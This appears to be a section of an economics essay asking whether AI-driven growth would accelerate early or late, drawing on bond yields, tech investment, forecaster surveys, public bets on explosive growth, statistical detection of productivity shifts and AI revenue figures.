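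Nordhaus expected the capital-output ratio to rise because he counts a better machine as more capital. Without that adjustment, his equation implies that the ratio would fall as growth sped up. This weakens one of his four unfavourable results but not the evidence from productivity, because productivity should rise with output in any successful automation boom.

The lab also excludes the elasticity of substitution and missing productivity gains because it can't get reliable estimates often enough. It chose to focus on direct economic effects rather than more speculative leading indicators. This reduces false alarms about AI's abilities, but if growth accelerated late, half the tracker could stay neutral until just before the acceleration began.

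Employment among young workers might react sooner than these national totals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes payroll data from 25,000 American firms alongside the tracker. Since ChatGPT came out, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, it has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Early-career workers made up only 7.4% of the sample, so losses among them could continue for some time with little effect on the national capital share. But Humlum and Vestergaard, whose research the lab cites, found a similar age pattern in Denmark that was unrelated to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI.

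## What markets, forecasters and bettors expect

Bond prices, companies' investment plans, surveys and bets depend on what people expect, so they could change years before output does. This makes them especially useful for anticipating late acceleration, which barely shows in growth figures beforehand.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow against their future income, which pushes interest rates up. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) therefore contain a forecast of AI's effects.

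The simplest version of the rule is *r* = *ρ* + *a*·*g*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. The more strongly people prefer a steady standard of living, the higher *a* is. If impatience is 1% a year and *a* is 1, expected growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to spend the money. A high rate would therefore show that investors expected either prosperity or disaster, but not which.

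Chow and colleagues tested the rule with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth over ten years, real rates on these bonds were about 0.6 points higher. When forecasters raised their growth forecasts by a point, rates rose by roughly half a point. But expected growth accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in rates and a tenth or less of the changes in them. No forecaster surveyed expected anything like 30% growth, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

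A bond's yield depends on growth over its whole life, so long-term yields could rise even if investors expected growth to stay ordinary until near the end of it. If investors were certain that growth would be 2% for nine years and 30% in the tenth, then with the numbers above, bonds maturing within nine years would yield 3%, but ten-year bonds would yield about 5.8%. If they instead expected 2% for five years and 7.6% for the next five, ten-year bonds would again yield about 5.8%, but seven-year bonds would already yield 4.6%. Yields at different maturities could therefore show years in advance whether growth will accelerate early or late, if investors' forecasts were right.

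### How much room current yields leave for explosive growth

Thirty-year US inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.7% in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. With impatience of 1% and a coefficient of 1, that corresponds to growth of 1.7% a year per person, which is entirely ordinary, although the Stanford tracker grades real rates as mild evidence of transformation. Investors are clearly not counting on explosive growth, but they could still think it fairly likely. Consider a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years:

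1. If growth stays ordinary, the $100 will be worth as much to its owner as it would have been without AI.
2. If growth explodes, the owner will be so rich that another $100 hardly matters. At the extreme, it is worth nothing to them.
3. If investors see a 20% chance of explosive growth, the bond's price today therefore falls by at most 20%.
4. Spread over 30 years, a price fall of 20% raises the yield by only about 0.7 percentage points.

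| Chance of explosive growth during the bond's life | Most it could add to a 10-year yield | Most it could add to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A yield of 2.7% could thus combine 2% for an ordinary future with 0.7 points for a one-in-five chance of explosive growth. A 50% chance would leave only 0.4% for the ordinary future. That is low but possible, since Chow and colleagues report a ten-year real rate of −0.2% in the United Kingdom at the end of 2022. Long-term yields are therefore strong evidence only against the view that explosive growth is nearly certain.

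Wachter and Wachter get a similarly small effect from a fuller model in which AI productivity occasionally jumps. For moderately cautious investors, the chance of such jumps raises the safe real rate from 3.6% to 4.2%, even when AI makes up the whole economy. People want to borrow because they expect growth, but they also want to save because it might not come. Faster growth would also shrink government debt relative to income and make default less likely, so government bond yields could rise by less than the safe rate, or even fall.

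Chow and colleagues discuss several other ways the rule could fail. If people care mainly about how much they have compared with others, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. New products can have a similar effect, because someone who expects a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a reason to save for it. And if neither households nor investors see the change coming, rates will not move.

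Bond market reactions to AI news fit the simple rule badly. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mostly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as judged by a crowdsourced forecast. Such news should have raised yields if it led investors to expect faster growth. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), suggested that investors had lowered their growth expectations, their estimate of extinction risk, or both.

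Workers who fear for their jobs might also save more, and Chow and colleagues note that this kind of personal risk lowers real interest rates in standard models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in one direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and in the opposite direction after releases of closed models. Investors seem to think AI matters for the economy, but these movements don't show whether they expect faster economic growth.

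### What technology companies' spending implies

Share prices are even harder to interpret than bond yields. Extinction would make shares worthless, governments might seize the profits from very powerful AI, and the companies that build it may not be listed on a stock exchange. Faster growth can also lower share prices, because higher interest rates reduce what distant profits are worth today.

Wachter and Wachter look at companies' investment instead. They calculate how much more productive AI must have become for the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even:

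1. In 2022, before the boom, the five companies invested $155 billion. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, this was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion.
2. Their investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to about $2,450 billion. Of this, $1,090 billion is an estimate for 2027, a year for which none of them has published a formal forecast.
3. After replacing worn-out equipment, they would have about 2.7 times their original stock. In the model, it makes sense to own that much only if AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

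AI made up only about 3% of output before the boom, so a productivity gain of this size raises GDP by about 5%. The gain is much larger if more booms follow. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and did not infer it from investment.

| Further booms by 2030 | Assumed chance | AI productivity compared with before 2024 | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year over seven years |
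|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 times | 5.4% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 7.2 times | 19.7% | 2.6 points |
| Two | 25% | 19.5 times | 58.2% | 6.8 points |

Wachter and Wachter call the case with two further booms a singularity, although output does not double by 2030 in that case. The dates of the booms are assumptions too, so the model provides no evidence on whether growth would rise early or late.

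Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a boom in the years after 2030. Large American companies paid dividends worth 1.06% of their share price in May 2026, and the estimate assumes that investors require a return of about 8%. For investors to get that return, dividends must grow by about 7% a year, which corresponds to a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold boom. The 4% figure is probably too high, because companies also return profits by buying back their own shares, and some dividend growth would happen without AI.

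The investment figures reflect what companies appear to believe, and companies can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter note that telecommunications firms built fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s for demand that did not come. Several companies may also each expect to win the same customers. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and the implied productivity gain still ranged from 2 times for Amazon to 6 times for Oracle.

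A more serious weakness is that the model adds AI output to the output of the rest of the economy, so bottlenecks never reduce the value of additional AI. If they did, the larger figures in the table would shrink considerably.

### Forecasts from AI companies

People who run AI companies make some of the highest forecasts. Amodei's is 10–15% growth a year, and Moll and Imas collected even higher ones. Wachter and Wachter quote Elon Musk, who said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, which would require growth of 12–15% a year.

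They also estimate what Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would be worth. If it did the work of 300 million people who each produced $175,000 a year, it would add $52 trillion to annual output. The US economy now produces a little over $30 trillion a year. Producing the $52 trillion would take three further booms in the model, one more than in its most extreme case.

These predictions are hard to compare with economists' forecasts because they rarely come with probabilities. Amodei says AI could produce 10–15% growth, but a person could believe that possible while expecting much less.

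### Forecasts from economists and other groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of different groups' forecasts. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast average US growth over two five-year periods, then did so again for a rapid-progress scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

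| Median forecast of annual growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave an 80% chance that growth in 2045–2049 would be between 1% and 7%. The AI experts' range was 2.3–9.3%. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% probability. Still, their forecast of 2.5% growth for the years to 2029 is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2%.

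The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives the economists' reasons. They cited ageing populations, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

The growth forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario look too low given the AI abilities it assumes. In the task model with an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5, growth rises by one percentage point for ten years if only about 5–7% of tasks become costless. AI and robots that surpass people at most tasks could do far more. Participants were warned that the scenario described AI's abilities, not its adoption, and economists expected many people to leave the labour force, which lowers output. Even so, the median economist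 must expect either that companies will use very little of what AI can do or that other problems will cancel most of the gain.

The medians also don't show that some people expect explosive growth. Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters, predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would multiply US output by about 260. Some AI experts also forecast growth well above 10%, but Karger and colleagues capped values at 10% when they pooled the answers. Opinions differed more within each group than between groups.

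Forecasts of average growth over two widely separated five-year periods cannot show whether participants expected growth to accelerate early or late. If growth stayed at 2.5% until 2034 and then exploded, every participant's forecast for 2025–2029 would have been right.

The Clark Center regularly polls prominent economists. Its *AI and Growth* survey asked the vaguer question of whether AI will substantially increase the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European panel's figures were 44%, 50% and 6%.

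The Clark Center's question did not define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, agreed because he saw a better-than-even chance that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. So an economist could vote yes without expecting growth anywhere near 5%. A 2023 poll of European economists, which Chow and colleagues cite, did give a figure, and 64% chose the answer that AI would raise world growth to 4–6% over the next decade, though many added that they expected less.

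### Two clusters of published estimates

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. The median is about 0.7 percentage points, using the midpoint of each range. Twelve lie between 0.07 and 2.8 points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

Most of the low estimates cover about ten years and assume that AI takes over or speeds up a limited share of today's tasks. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American research group's forecasting tool, AI's contribution peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then declines. The estimate of 18 points comes from a model in which AI can do all work within 20 years, and the estimate of 30 comes from GATE. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

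The list mixes TFP, labour productivity and GDP, as well as American and European estimates, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap between 2.8 and 18. The gap exists mainly because only some models allow for AI replacing people completely. Cunningham concludes that disagreement about growth comes mostly from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues found the reverse among the experts they surveyed, who disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. Both findings can be correct, because Cunningham compared published models, while Karger and colleagues compared people who were all given the same descriptions of AI.

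### The bets and their terms

People who bet on growth have to agree on a number, a data source and a deadline, which many predictions of explosive growth lack. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet made in August 2026, in which Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet against Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US growth would explode by the end of 2033.

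Matthew Barnett, who helped build GATE, made two older bets on world output, one with Ted Sanders and one with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* sets out both. Caplan also made a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which he describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

| Bet | Barnett, Karnofsky or MacAskill's side wins if | Deadline | Their stake against the other side's | Break-even chance |
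|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | Real US GDP per person is at least 15% above its peak of a year or more earlier | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Sanders | World output or primary energy use in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% | 1 January 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000 in shares | 20% |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% | 1 January 2043 | $500 against $2,000 in shares | 20% |
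| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output in some year is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |

At odds of 4:1, the break-even chance of explosive growth, at which neither side expects to gain, is 20%. MacAskill should accept the bet if he thinks the chance is higher, and Moll should accept if he thinks it is lower. An economist sides with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*.

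MacAskill's side may need to be more confident than the odds suggest, because if it wins, it will be paid when everybody is richer and money matters less. Expected growth raises interest rates for the same reason. Adjusting for inflation does not solve this. Barnett and his opponents agreed to pay in shares bought in 2023 because a fixed sum could be trivial after explosive growth. MacAskill will have any winnings paid to charity.

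### What each bet could settle

The 2026 bet compares GDP per person in each quarter with its highest level in any quarter at least a year before, which excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and then returned to 98 within a year, it would have grown by 15.3%, but Moll and Ho would not have to pay because it would still be below its old peak. For the other side to win, it would need to reach 115. The terms also count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

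Growth of 15% would show that acceleration had begun, but not which kind. In Christiano's simple economy, where AI output triples every year, MacAskill's side would win only a year or so before the first one-year doubling began. If growth instead stayed near 15% for several years before climbing further, that would be early acceleration. The threshold is also so high that even the 15.4% growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would barely meet it, because population growth makes the per-person figure slightly lower.

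A win for Moll and Ho would be evidence against an early acceleration that leads to output doubling within a year by the mid-2030s. It would provide almost no evidence about late acceleration or an explosion in the 2040s. The bet also covers only the United States, so it would miss an acceleration that began elsewhere.

Barnett's bets allow another nine years and cover the whole world. Barnett expects growth to explode because AI workers can multiply much faster than people. Caplan expects bottlenecks to prevent this, especially political ones such as building permits that take a decade. A year of 30% growth would prove Caplan wrong about those obstacles, but it could come after either ten years of rising growth or ten years of normal growth. The bet with Sanders also has an energy condition, which tests for physical expansion and could be met even if statisticians failed to measure the extra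 output. The bets will go unpaid if Yudkowsky is right that an AI will kill everybody while growth is still normal.

Karnofsky's bet depends on the level of output, not on its growth in any one year. Output would quadruple in 20 years if it grew by 7.2% a year, or by 3% a year for 15 years and then 21% a year for five. Caplan will judge the result and has promised to count production that official statistics leave out, such as the output of factories that AI systems run in space. Because of the clause about output halving, the bet tests whether AI changes the economy drastically in either direction, so a payment after a catastrophe would not support either view of growth.

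These bets on world output would be more informative together. If output quadrupled before it first grew by 30% in a year, growth must have been far above normal for many years, and a one-year doubling after that would be a clear case of early acceleration. If output was still close to where 3% annual growth would have put it when it first grew by 30% in a year, the acceleration would have been late.

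## Which growth data would tell early from late acceleration

A government that wants to prepare for faster growth has to judge each new figure as it comes out, which is hard because the figures swing a lot from year to year. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, American labour productivity rose by 4.5% in 1992 and by 0.1% in 1993, and neither figure is a good guide to the trend. An acceleration becomes visible only once it is larger than swings like these or has lasted long enough for them to average out.

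### How many years a rise in growth takes to show

The standard deviation, σ, describes how far a typical year lies from the average. For yearly productivity growth it was 1.56 percentage points between 1948 and 2023, around an average of 2.1%. Between 1990 and 2019 it was 1.28 points. Suppose growth now rises permanently by δ points. The time needed to notice follows in four steps:

1. The average of *n* years typically misses the true growth rate by σ/√*n*.
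2. An economist who wants to raise a false alarm only 5% of the time should announce a rise only if this average is at least 1.64 × σ/√*n* above the old rate.
3. For a real rise to have an 80% chance of passing that bar, δ must exceed it by another 0.84 × σ/√*n*.
4. So δ must be at least 2.49 × σ/√*n*, which gives *n* = 6.2 × σ²/δ².

| Lasting rise in yearly growth | Years needed if σ = 1.3 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
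|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 42 | 56 | 99 |
| 1 point | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| 2 points | 2.6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 3.5 points | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 |

The last column is about right for business output, which fluctuates more than productivity because recessions cut working hours.

The formula understates the years needed because it treats the old growth rate as known exactly. Select Statistics, a statistics consultancy, gives a version for comparing two groups of equal size when both averages are uncertain. This version doubles the years needed after the change and requires as many before it, so detecting a one-point rise at σ = 1.5 would take 28 years of data from each period. With only 12 earlier years, such as 2007–2019, no number of later years would be enough.

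If annual productivity growth has a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 percentage points, confirming the 0.8-point rise in American productivity growth since 2019 would take about 22 years of data, and fewer than seven years have passed. Even if the old growth rate were known exactly, chance alone would produce a rise this large over that period about 8% of the time.

At σ = 1.5, one year of data is enough to detect a much larger rise, one of 3.7 points. In the simple economy where AI output adds to human output, the first year with a rise that large ends three years before the first one-year doubling begins if AI output grows 2.5-fold a year. The gap is two years if AI output triples each year, one year if it quadruples, and zero if it grows tenfold.

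### How long economists took to notice the 1990s

Economists now date the 1990s productivity acceleration to the middle of the decade. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the long-run growth estimates that forecasters published at the time.

| Estimate published early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
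| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The estimates barely moved for four years, then jumped shortly before the boom ended in the recession of 2001. Economists were just as slow in the 1970s, when they took about five years to realize how much productivity growth had fallen.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes both episodes well. Each year, forecasters moved their estimate of trend growth about 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure. At that rate, they would need almost six years to recognise half of a permanent one-percentage-point rise in growth. No sensible forecaster would keep using this rule in a growth explosion. If growth jumped from 2% to 15%, the rule would put the trend at only 3.5% a year later.

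This caution was reasonable, because earlier surges had faded. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article *Has the productivity trend steepened in the 1990s?* noted that faster productivity growth had often reflected the business cycle rather than a change in the trend.

The early figures were also too low. According to The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026), official data in September 1996 showed average productivity growth of 0.89% a year for 1989–1995. By February 2000 the estimate for those years had risen to 1.40%, partly because statisticians had begun to count software as investment, and it is now 1.51%. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in 1996 that the data were missing gains from computers.

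Revisions to productivity data are still large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated 2024 productivity growth at 2.3% in *Productivity up 2.3 percent in 2024* (2025), but its November 2026 release puts it at 3.2%. That 0.9-point revision is larger than the whole pickup in growth since 2019.

### What growth in 2029 would reveal

A single year can still be informative if the hypotheses predict very different growth. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for the United States put growth in the year to January 2030 at 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%. Suppose the actual figure is 2.5%, and that growth normally varies around its expected value with a σ of 1.5:

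1. The result is 0.1 points from the modest scenario, or 0.07 standard deviations. It is 2.9 points from the substantial scenario, or 1.93 standard deviations.
2. On a bell curve, the relative likelihood of a result *z* standard deviations from the centre is e^(−*z*²/2). This gives 0.998 for the modest scenario and 0.154 for the substantial one.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 6.5, so the result favours the modest scenario by about 6.5 to 1.

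Someone who had considered the two scenarios equally likely should now give the modest one a probability of 87%. The odds in its favor depend heavily on σ, and fall to about 3 to 1 if σ is 2.

The extreme scenario's 15.4% growth is 12.9 points above the 2.5% result, a gap of almost nine standard deviations. The formula then gives odds of more than a quadrillion to one, which overstates the evidence because deep recessions are more common than a bell curve implies. Still, only a slump far worse than that of 2009 in the same year could have turned 15.4% growth into 2.5%, so the result would all but rule this scenario out.

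Ordinary growth is not evidence against late acceleration, because under late acceleration growth would also stay ordinary until shortly before a singularity. Suppose a person gives equal chances to an early acceleration that follows the substantial scenario, to a late one, and to none. After growth of 2.5%, the chance of early acceleration falls from 33% to 7%, while the other two rise to 46% each, because ordinary growth is equally likely under both. The 7% applies only to an early acceleration that should have started by 2029, because one that begins in 2040 would leave growth in 2029 unchanged.

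Growth data from before 2029 will be less useful for telling the milder scenarios apart. In the simplified versions of the three paths, growth in 2027 is 2.2% on the modest path, 3.3% on the substantial path and 7% on the extreme path. Actual growth of 2.2% would favour the modest path over the substantial one by only 1.3 to 1, but over the extreme one by about 170 to 1. If growth then stayed on the modest path for two more years, the combined odds against the substantial path would be more than 20 to 1.

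### What can hide a real acceleration

These calculations treat errors as random, but some errors could push measured growth in the same direction for years.

In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson describes AI as plausibly the newest general purpose technology, one with many uses across all kinds of production, like electricity or the computer. To benefit from such a technology, firms have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Statisticians count most of this effort as a cost, although it is an investment.

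Suppose a firm's 100 workers each produce one unit a year. The firm moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, so measured output falls to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5%. The firm is still producing as much as before, but five units' worth of its output is plans and training. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity then jumps by 16%, although the true gain is 10%.

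Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity growth is first too low and later too high. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes evidence for it in earlier technologies. Productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year for 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine appeared, then about twice as fast for ten years from 1915. Computers may have followed the same pattern, with 25 slow years before the acceleration of 1995–2005. A J-curve would make an early acceleration look later and more sudden than it was.

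GDP also leaves out most of what people do for themselves. If a household stops paying an accountant $300 and prepares its tax return with a $20 AI subscription, it gets the same service but spends $280 less. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to household use of AI in their scenarios because such use lies largely outside GDP.

Errors in price indices also distort measured growth, because real output is spending divided by a price index. Suppose a program becomes 30% more useful when its maker adds AI, and its price rises by 10%. Adjusted for quality, the price has fallen by about 15%. If the index doesn't account for the improvement, it shows a 10% price rise and no increase in output per copy sold. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen recently and that new AI features may be part of the reason. New products are even harder to measure because they have no earlier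 price for comparison.

Errors like these lower measured growth only while the missing part of the economy is growing relative to the rest. If true growth were 3% and measured growth 2%, the missing part would reach about 5% of true output after five years, which is believable. If true growth were 10% and measured growth 3%, it would reach 28% over the same period. Mismeasurement could therefore conceal the beginning of an early acceleration, but it could hardly conceal several years of very fast growth.

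### What can imitate one

Recessions and recoveries can both produce high growth figures. Business output rose by 7.2% in 2021, but only after falling by 2.8% in 2020, so it grew by about 2.1% a year over the two years. Productivity rose by 5.2% during the 2020 recession because hours fell even further than output, but its growth averaged an unremarkable 1.7% a year over 2020–2022. Productivity also rose by 3.9% in 2009, in the middle of a severe recession.

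CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the current pickup resembles 2009 more than the 1990s, because it comes from falling hours instead of faster output growth. The latest figures support the claim about output but not the one about hours. Hours were flat in 2024, rose by 0.4% in 2025, and rose by another 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Output has grown by about 2.7% a year since late 2019, much more slowly than the 4.5–5.8% a year between 1996 and 1999, when hours also rose quickly.

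Flat hours don't rule out AI as a cause, since AI that replaced workers would have this effect. A better test is whether output speeds up. If hours fall while output keeps growing at its old rate, the economy is sustaining the same growth with less labor, which is not the kind of acceleration that matters for a singularity.

Population changes affect output directly. If total working hours grew by 2% a year instead of 0.4%, for example because of immigration, output would grow about 1.6 percentage points faster with no improvement in technology. Measuring output per hour removes this effect, though output per hour can still change when the mix of workers changes.

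An investment boom is harder to separate from AI's effect because companies are investing in AI. Total factor productivity (TFP) helps because it excludes the contribution of additional equipment. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, TFP growth in the year to January 2030 is 1.2%, 2.3% or 7.3%, compared with 1.0% without AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimates that TFP in private business grew 0.8% in 2025, and that its growth slowed in each of the last two years. A boom that raised output but left TFP growth near 1% would probably end when the spending did, unless machines could already do nearly all work.

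### Whether the gains are spreading

A broad technology should eventually improve productivity in many industries, but so far the gains have been uneven. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity rose 2.4% in businesses outside farming in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but fell 0.1% in manufacturing.

The same release shows a surprisingly large rise of 5.0% over the year in productivity at corporations outside finance, which produce about half of GDP. If that and the 2.4% for all non-farm businesses were both accurate, productivity in the remaining businesses must have fallen by about 3%, which seems unlikely. The gap more probably comes from a difference in method. The bureau calculates the corporate figure from costs and incomes, and these corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%. The bureau also cut its estimate of this sector's productivity growth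 in 2025 from 2.9% to 2.1%. The 5.0% is worth watching, but it would count as acceleration only if it held up after revision and appeared in the broader figures too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker shows no break in output or productivity.

Comparing countries can also help. A rebound or a change in tax policy may lift one economy for a year or two. Faster growth in several countries at once, strongest where companies use AI most, would be hard to explain without AI. But an acceleration could start in a single country, so waiting for it to spread would delay detection.

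### AI revenue as an earlier signal

AI sales could reveal an approaching acceleration before growth data do, because company accounts show amounts too small to notice in national totals. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced annualized revenue of about $30 billion, roughly 300 times its level in 2023. That was less than 0.03% of world output, which is about $111 trillion.

If all AI output is worth 0.1% of world output, or about $110 billion, and triples every year, it adds only 0.2 points to world growth, less than the usual forecast error. To add 3.7 points, the rise we could detect in a single year of American data, AI would have to reach nearly 2% of world output, or about $2 trillion. That would take another 2.7 years, so on this path AI revenue could give that much extra warning.

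Revenue is still far below the tens of trillions of dollars at which Christiano would consider early acceleration very likely. Growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion would take a little over four years if revenue tripled every year, and almost seven if it doubled.

The growth rate of AI revenue matters as much as its size. In the simple additive economy, revenue can grow at most threefold a year and still pass the four-year test, so growth that stayed well above that rate would be a sign of late acceleration. Anthropic's revenue grew almost sevenfold a year between 2023 and spring 2026, but one company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, and fast growth is easier from a tiny base. How fast AI revenue grows after it passes 1% of world output will be much more informative.

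Extrapolating Anthropic's revenue growth that far is unsafe. At the same pace, its revenue would reach $9 trillion in three more years and be more than twenty times the size of today's world economy in six. Either its growth slows sharply or the world economy grows explosively, and we can't tell which from the trend alone. Revenue from useful but limited AI could also reach hundreds of billions of dollars and then level off. The case for explosive growth would be far stronger if revenue were already in the trillions and still tripling.

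Revenue also differs from value added, which is what GDP measures. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI tool. The tool's maker pays $60 to an AI developer, which pays $40 to a cloud company. The three sellers have combined revenue of $200 but at most $100 of value added, because revenue counts the payments to suppliers more than once. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output, which involves the same double counting.

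Even the $100 may add nothing to GDP. If the law firm cancelled an older $100 program to pay for the tool, one supplier has replaced another, and national output rises only if the firm does more or better work with the same resources. Revenue can also understate the benefit of AI. If a $100 tool saves the firm $1,000 and competition then cuts its price to $10, AI revenue falls while the benefit stays the same. Revenue is therefore best read together with productivity in the industries that buy AI.

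Late acceleration can take two forms in these data. Companies might sell AI widely, with sales multiplying so fast that they stay negligible until shortly before the singularity. Or, as Yudkowsky expects, the decisive system might be a prototype that nobody sells, so revenue would not help predict the acceleration either.

| Observation | Early acceleration | Late acceleration, before the last year or two | No acceleration |
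|---|---|---|---|
| World growth | Well above 3% for several years | Around 3% | Around 3%, or modestly higher |
| Change in the growth rate | Rises over several years, by more than a rebound can explain | Ordinary ups and downs, then a sudden jump | Ordinary ups and downs, or one small lasting rise |
| American TFP growth | Climbs past 2% a year, unless nearly all growth comes from added machines | Around 1% | Around 1%, or modestly higher |
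| Spread across sectors and countries | Gains reach most industries that use AI, then more and more countries | Gains mostly at AI companies and their suppliers | Gains uneven, or widespread but small |
| AI revenue | Trillions of dollars, growing up to about threefold a year | Under about 2% of world output but growing fourfold a year or faster, or small because nobody sells the best AI | Growth slows while AI is still a small part of the economy |
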